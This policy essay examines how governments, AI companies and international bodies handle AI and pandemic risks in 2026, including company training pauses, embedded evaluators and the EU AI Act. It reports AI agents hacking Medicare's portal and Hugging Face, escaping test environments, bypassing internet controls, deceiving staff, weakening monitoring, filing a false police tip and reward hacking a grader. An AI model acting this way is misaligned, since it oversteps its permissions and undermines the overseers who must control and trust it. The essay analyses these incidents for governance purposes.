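On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It lacked a public model's usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

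Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events after the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. It told the Australian government at 2.42 am on 10 September, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't notice the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

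The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach after 92 days. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and nine more before the news reached the prime minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government. OpenAI says in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* that it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Four weeks is a long time for that, especially because anyone else who found the flaw in the portal could still have used it.

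But Australia apparently didn't detect the intrusion itself, and wouldn't have known about it if OpenAI had kept quiet. On 25 May, less than four weeks before the breach, ministers had signed an agreement with Britain for the two countries' institutes to share information on advanced AI, including its use in cyber attacks. The agreement didn't help because neither institute would have heard about a company's internal test.

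Other governments are just as dependent on companies for information. In October Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on an American government website and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken its monitoring systems. Companies that disclose incidents deserve some credit, but nobody can count the ones a company missed or chose not to report. A company that looks hard for bad behaviour and publishes what it finds will also seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look.

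A legal duty to report incidents would help if it defined them broadly enough. California's definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials need to hear about incidents that hurt nobody, because these give the most warning. Australia now plans an AI safety law for 2027, and a taskforce is examining whether OpenAI committed a crime.

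### Unused power or lack of capacity

This record could mean that governments have decisive power over AI and have chosen not to use it. Anthropic told investors that some proposed American laws could nationalise advanced AI systems or force companies to shut them down. The White House stopped Utah's bill with a letter, and may have shut British testers out of new models with a private request. In November Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, said it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive, but it did so within six days, after Trump and the vice-president pressed its directors.

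The US government also decides who may buy those chips. According to licensing records, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had been shipped. The department waited until November to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Withholding chips could slow a rival's progress towards dangerous systems, but it wouldn't make American systems safer.

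The record could also mean that officials lack the knowledge, speed and political backing to use their power well. The American centre has a budget of $10 million and no permanent head. A misdirected email delayed Australia's response, and Britain's ministers had to negotiate for the right to look at new models. Many of the national security practitioners surveyed earlier in 2026 complained of the same weaknesses. Governments would also struggle to justify banning a model in court if they couldn't test it.

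In the United States, the main obstacle seems to be a lack of political backing. Improving the government's knowledge of AI would be fairly cheap, since matching AISI's budget would cost about $70 million more a year, and the administration has acted within days or weeks when it cared about the outcome. More reports on AI risk are therefore unlikely to change much while the president calls such warnings a hoax. Britain, by contrast, has built one of the best testing teams in any government, but the companies it tests are mostly American, and its ministers hesitate to put conditions on the sale of those companies' products.

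Both governments are open to outside influence. Lau and colleagues report that in October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could ask a court to block a model only if it posed an immediate and predictable danger of harm on the scale that California's law counts as catastrophic. The draft would also have overridden that law. Safety campaigners called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic then said that it would change the wording on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. The campaigners changed only a company's proposal, but bills often begin as such proposals.

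## What AI laboratories can do without governments

An AI company can stop a training run or withhold a model on the day it decides to, without new legislation or public funding. It also knows far more about its systems than any official does. These are good reasons to think that laboratories can do more than governments to reduce the risks from AI. Laboratories have less influence over pandemics, although they can make it harder to get an AI system's help in designing a pathogen.

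### Speed and technical knowledge

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He points out that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. But companies can be slow too. OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to document its agent's break-in at Medicare.

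The companies' advantage in knowledge is clearer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a problem that staff noticed in February while training Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The model had begun to address notes in its code to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Training was rewarding it for appealing to the grader, which is a form of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly). Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. A government inspector who tested the finished model would have had little chance of working out what went wrong or when.

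To see what such flaws can lead to, Anthropic trained another model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It had misbehaved less before the extra training. Another AI model simulated the systems it attacked, so the experiment can't show how often such a model would do real damage. But it suggests that routine quality control inside a company could prevent serious harm, and only the company can do most of that work.

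By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them as faulty.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In its research clusters, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited version of these abilities fairly quickly.

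OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. On 7 August it had said that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, which gave it a second reason for caution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason before. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

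Anthropic models also got into real computer systems during tests that summer. The company halted outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run bypassed the controls on its internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer.

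| Company | What it stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Some weeks, ending by 31 August | Testers had to follow stricter practices |
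| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks | New software to detect and block escapes, though some tasks were still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | From late September | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards |

OpenAI's new monitoring software tracks a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems for investigation. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. No law required OpenAI to do this, and few officials would have known enough to ask for it.

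But the pauses in August lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI wrote new requirements for its largest run, judged that it had met them, and restarted the run ten days after telling the public it was on hold. A company that wanted to restart early could have done the same with weaker requirements.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also says it believes that the safeguards it already used on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The company had the necessary knowledge and software but wasn't using them on all of its own research.

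After the incident, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a set task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but a company should expect a model it has just trained to avoid one kind of misbehaviour to do well on a test for it. Before the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is probably the best example of a company voluntarily withholding a model. It also suggests OpenAI had not yet solved the problem that caused the July incident.

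### Anthropic's weaker promise

A company can make its restraint more predictable by publishing the conditions under which it will stop. Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relies on *TIME*'s account of the new policy, reports that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed that it led in AI and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

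The new condition makes some sense, because a company that is behind may achieve little by stopping while the leader continues. But if every company adopted the same rule, only the leader would have to delay, and the companies could disagree about who that was. A promise to match competitors' safety efforts also does little if the competitors aren't trying.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange between Amodei and the campaigner Nathan Calvin about how cautious the company is. Calvin pointed to the weakened policy and to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both men's claims are mostly accurate, as far as Mowshowitz can tell. They suggest that Anthropic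 will give up some revenue for safety, but not its place among the leading AI developers.

### Why a company may not want to slow down alone

Suppose that two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down for a year. Each company scores the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), considering both its profits and the danger of a catastrophe. The scores are invented, and only their order matters for now.

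| | B slows down | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A keeps going** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by slowing down. A is therefore better off continuing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both continue and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

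A promise to slow down doesn't solve the problem, because each company gains by breaking it. A fine of more than one point for continuing could solve it, because each company would then do better by slowing down, whatever its competitor did. Governments can impose such a fine, but companies can't easily fine each other.

The people who run A might be more frightened of a catastrophe than this. Suppose they value racing ahead alone at only 2.5, which is less than the 3 they get if both companies slow down. Now A wants to slow down if B does, but still doesn't want to do it alone. If *p* is the probability that B will slow down, A's expected scores are:

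*slow down: 3p + 1(1 − p)*

*keep going: 2.5p + 2(1 − p)*

The first is higher when *p* is more than two-thirds. Here A needs only good evidence that B will slow down, not the threat of a fine. Outside inspectors could provide some of that evidence. Nobody can tell from the companies' statements which situation they are in, because a company that intended to break its promise would also say it would slow down if others did.

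More than two companies are in the AI race, so one that refuses to slow down can undermine an agreement among the others. Anthropic said after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

OpenAI's August pause doesn't fit the simplest version of the model, since the company slowed down without waiting for anybody. But the pause was short and followed an embarrassing failure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason both to avoid another such failure and to release models quickly. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But Anthropic had also halted some of its riskier training, so the two companies' behaviour differed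 less than this statement suggests.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that AI companies don't need to slow down together if each holds back its models until they're ready. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he gave Meta's own delay as an example. But a company that misjudges the danger can harm more than itself and its customers. In July the victims of OpenAI's mistake included another company, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Zuckerberg's argument also works better for releases than for training, since a model can do damage before anyone sells it.

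### What employees and Amodei asked for

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools that would help the world "pace" AI development. IFP, an American think tank, later put the number at over 1,300. The signers were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signers he had spoken to wanted the companies to be able to slow down at some point, with help from a third party, but didn't want a pause now.

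The letter is useful evidence because its signers know the technology and chose to address the government rather than their own employers. They apparently didn't think a company could solve the problem by itself. But signing a letter is easier than refusing to work on a model, so it doesn't show how much they would sacrifice. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders signed. Its August post distinguishes slowing down within a company, which the company can do alone, from pacing the whole field, which requires industry and government to coordinate.

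Amodei went further in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with an appeal to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment.

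A company can take the first step at any time. The second is harder, partly because American antitrust law restricts agreements in which competitors limit what they produce. This may be why Anthropic calls for a "lawful" way to coordinate. The third requires governments, since no company can bind a competitor in another country.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares four ways in which companies could pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree on the conditions in advance, share an auditor and all pause if it finds such capabilities in any one company's model, or be required by law to test and pause. The pauses of 2026 were at best the voluntary kind, and the companies didn't pause together. A shared auditor would help in the second version of the two-company example,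 but in the first version the companies would still be tempted to ignore the auditor.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use at least a set share of their computing power for safety research. Auditors with extensive access would check that they did, and companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results to stop them from passing off other work as safety research. The government would adjust the minimum share according to how capable the best models were, so the scheme would depend on a government able to measure capabilities well.

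### The first embedded evaluators

By early December 2026 Anthropic had largely kept its commitment to let evaluators in, while OpenAI had kept only part of its own.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company is keeping its promises. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a financial interest in the industry it is judging.

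METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is a more convincing choice because it relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though companies give it access to their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers and office space. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that the team can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, except for limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of how the models are built.

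A separate METR review, published on 5 November, illustrates what such access can reveal. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. So Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down, as we would expect from the two-company example. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks, and its team disagreed about some of the findings.

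Readers can't fully check the result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company had "redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what caused the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help competitors speed up too. The second reason makes sense for safety, but a company with something to hide could also use it.

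OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

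Most of these arrangements fall well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

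Apollo secured some useful protections. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when redactions weaken its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes, rightly it seems, that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

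Government pressure may also have contributed to the programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California had just sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general called a loss of control. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI might have invited the assessors anyway, but the companies' behaviour in 2026 doesn't show what they would do if they had nothing to fear from governments.

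Evaluators may not understand what they find, even with generous access. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports Greenblatt found were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The new assessors have more time. If they started when OpenAI announced the programme, Transluce's six weeks will end around the new year and Apollo's four months will end in March 2027. OpenAI will then decide whether to invite them back.

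## What international bodies can and cannot do

Companies cannot stop foreign competitors from training dangerous models, and governments need permission to inspect biology laboratories abroad. These limits matter because a virus that escapes in one country can reach most others within weeks, and people anywhere can copy an AI model once its developer publishes it.

Strict rules in one country can also push work elsewhere, as one of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees pointed out. Suppose that a country carries out a share *h* of the world's riskiest biological experiments and bans them. A fraction *f* of the banned work moves abroad, where each experiment is *d* times as likely to cause an accident. Then:

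*fall in the world's risk = h × (1 − f × d)*

Suppose a country that does half of this work bans it, and 40 per cent of the banned work moves abroad. If the new laboratories are as careful as the old ones, the total risk falls by 30 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent it would fall if none of the work moved. If they are twice as dangerous, the risk falls by only 10 per cent, and if they are three times as dangerous, it rises by 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agreement that covered every country could achieve much more than a national ban.

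Such agreements are rare because most international bodies depend on states for their mandate, money and any enforcement. A state that dislikes a rule can usually refuse to sign, ignore the rule after signing, or withdraw.

### Reporting an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak might be an international emergency. The WHO can also follow up press reports and rumours by asking the government to confirm them. It learned of Covid-19 in roughly this way on 31 December 2019, when its office in China noticed a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website.

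The WHO can't enter a country uninvited or fine a government that withholds information. Chinese laboratories had the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus at least a week before anyone published it on 11 January 2020. In recordings obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials complained privately that month about how little China was telling them, while the organisation praised China in public. It probably feared losing its limited access if it criticised China. Moderna and American government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days after the sequence was published, so earlier publication might have brought the vaccine forward by about a week.

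Governments that promptly report outbreaks or new variants may suffer for it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. This gives health ministers a reason to wait for further tests before notifying the World Health Organization.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations came into force in September 2025. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each government to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for surveillance and laboratories. They gave the WHO no inspectors and no power to impose penalties. The United States is not bound by the amendments because it rejected them in July 2025, partly on the grounds that they threatened its sovereignty. That objection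 is hard to accept, because the WHO's emergency recommendations are still only advice.

### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO's laboratories. Its health minister complained that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The dispute led to a 2011 arrangement for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers that use the samples promise some of their vaccines or other help in return.

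The Pandemic Agreement would extend this bargain to other diseases. The World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member has a vote, adopted it in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing, at least half of it donated.

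Twenty per cent of the roughly 11 billion Covid-19 vaccine doses that manufacturers made in 2021 would have been about 2.2 billion. COVAX, the scheme that supplied poorer countries, took until January 2022 to deliver its first billion. But manufacturers would have to agree to take part, and a frightened government could still stop doses from leaving its territory. India, COVAX's main supplier, held back exports in the spring of 2021 when its own epidemic was at its worst.

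Negotiators left the details of the exchange to an annex, which was due by May 2026 and is still unfinished in December 2026. Developing countries want contracts that guarantee them a share of what companies make from their samples. Countries with large drug industries worry that such contracts would slow research and deter companies. Governments can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and then 60 of them must ratify it. The Pandemic Agreement therefore has no legal force five years after the Assembly decided to negotiate it.

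### What the WHO lost when America left

The American withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. The United States had provided roughly a sixth of the WHO's funding. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff. Other members agreed to raise their compulsory fees by a fifth, but those fees had covered only a small part of the WHO's spending. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, which donors often reserve for particular diseases.

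It is hard to say how much this raises the risk of a catastrophe, because much of the WHO's work has little to do with pandemics. The loss of information may matter more than the loss of money. The United States has been negotiating health deals with individual countries, some of which give it access to samples of new pathogens. These deals could protect Americans fairly well, but they also give the countries that sign them less reason to share samples through the WHO on terms that would help everyone else.

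### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and now has almost 190 member states. It bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. About four people work in its support unit in Geneva. In 2020 Ord put its annual budget at $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant's. The budget of Britain's AI Security Institute is more than fifty times as large.

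The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Member states are supposed to send in a form each year about their high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and related activities, but many don't. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff and can inspect chemical factories.

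The Soviet Union helped draft the ban on biological weapons and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the Soviet government blamed on bad meat. Other countries learned the scale of the programme mainly from scientists who defected, beginning in 1989.

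Negotiators spent six years on a system of declarations and visits to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected it in 2001. The Bush administration argued that visits would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. The concern about missing cheats has some force, because the same tanks can grow vaccine or anthrax, and staff can sterilise them before a visitor arrives. But a programme as big as the Soviet one would have been hard to hide from regular inspections, and even a modest chance of discovery might deter a government. Inspections would do much less to stop a few people working in a rented room, and screening DNA orders is a better defence against them.

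Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to verify compliance. AI could help analysts search satellite images, scientific papers and purchasing records for signs of a weapons programme. Inspectors would still have to visit suspected sites, and they would need the host government's permission to enter.

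### Summits, panels and reports on AI

International bodies have even less power over AI. The main ones produce information and promises:

| Body | What it produces | What it can't compel |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Declarations by governments and voluntary promises by companies | Governments to sign, or companies to keep their promises |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews of the evidence by about 100 experts | Governments to act on the evidence |
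| United Nations scientific panel | Yearly summaries by 40 experts, on civilian AI only | Companies to supply data |
| Network of national testing institutes | Shared methods and joint tests | Developers to hand over a model |

At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States, China and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the second, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. At the Paris summit in 2025, the American and British governments refused to sign the final declaration. Anthropic has since weakened its promise to pause, and the summits had no power to prevent this.

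The summits' best effects have come through national governments. Sunak announced Britain's testing institute around the Bletchley meeting, and other countries then set up similar bodies. These governments might have done this without a summit, but hosting one gives a prime minister a reason to announce something.

The scientific reports may help more slowly. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, lists disagreement over basic facts among the obstacles to cooperation. Joint reports by experts from many countries could narrow such disagreements, and the first International AI Safety Report has already provided a common vocabulary. Wilkinson and colleagues use its division of AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. But they think the United Nations generally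 can't override sovereign states on technology and lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up.

China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position while the UN can't inspect anyone's laboratories. By contrast, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

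### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could do more about AI than all these bodies, because they are home to most of the leading developers. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

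China and the United States described their AI dialogue differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would take place in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Who attends matters more than the name. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the September talks. They are senior enough to get decisions made, but their main job is trade, so either side could be tempted to use cooperation on AI as leverage in trade negotiations.

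Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of them. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). An incident channel could help. If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American power company's computers, a quick call from Beijing might stop Washington from treating it as an attack. But the Chinese company would first have to report the incident to Beijing.

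Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on chips for China.

After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he described a narrower agreement covering only "major" military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A missile defence system that picks its own targets would break the first version but perhaps not the second. According to VOA, no written statement from the summit mentions either version. TechRadar's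 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons covered much less, but the White House did put it in writing.

The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. It is unclear whether the round took place. Three days before that date, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would be a practical place to start, since each country could impose the same requirement on its own companies without letting in the other's inspectors.

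### The European exception

The European Union can pass laws that bind companies directly, and its AI Act covers anyone who sells a general-purpose model in its 27 member states. These models, such as those behind popular chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Their developers must provide technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models that might cause large-scale harm must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, might cause such harm.

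These duties began in August 2025, though developers of models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission, the Union's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- test a model itself or appoint experts to do so
- order a developer to reduce a serious risk
- restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn from the European market
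- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a violation. The Commission can also withdraw a model, which could cost a company even more. Neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart has a similar power. But the Commission has held these powers for only four months, and using the strongest ones would probably provoke the American government. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March that industry lobbying, fear of American retaliation and worries about growth had already moved the Union away from safety and towards "competitiveness".

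European rules sometimes change products elsewhere, because making one version for the whole world can be cheaper than making two. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. It should be strongest for rules about how a company builds and tests a model. If a company has to test a model for help with biological weapons before selling it in France, it already has the results when it sells the same model in Brazil. The effect should be weaker for anything a company can switch on or off by country, such as a label or an extra filter.

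Companies can also stay out of the European market. In 2024 Meta withheld some image-processing models from European customers, blaming unpredictable regulation. It later refused to sign the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. A company is less likely to give up Europe altogether, because it is one of the world's richest markets.

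The law's greatest weakness is that its duties mostly depend on a company selling something in Europe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare during internal tests, which involved no sales. Developers who follow the code of practice assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, which may help with models they intend to sell. But most of the law's duties might not apply to a model that an American company used only for its own research.

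### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. The United States has little reason to constrain its companies through a treaty, since it can regulate them at home. China can't accept outsiders examining the inner workings of its models. Middle-sized countries such as Britain want investment, and poorer ones want access to the technology. A disaster could weaken all these objections at once.

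They give several precedents. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to agreements on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new capital rules for banks and a board to monitor the global financial system. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, led to stronger national cyber security agencies. In such cases, they find, governments responded best when they could use existing institutions and experts.

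Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had adopted a convention requiring states to warn one another of nuclear accidents that could spread across borders. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already existed for almost thirty years. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and giving testing institutes formal powers for emergencies. Governments should also decide beforehand what would trigger those powers.

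This is good advice, but the evidence that progress needs a crisis is weaker. A researcher who starts with well-known reforms and looks for disasters behind them will usually find one, and miss the disasters that changed little. Covid-19 killed millions more people than Chernobyl, yet the main treaty it inspired isn't in force, and the United States has left the World Health Organization, which oversees it. Wilkinson and colleagues do treat the pandemic as a cautionary tale, and they accept that crises often produce bad rules. An AI catastrophe might also be so large that nobody could apply its lessons.

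Smaller shocks may be enough to prompt more limited agreements. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on their incident channel about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although officials may have been planning it anyway. The attack and other incidents that summer led to the White House accord, which is not binding.

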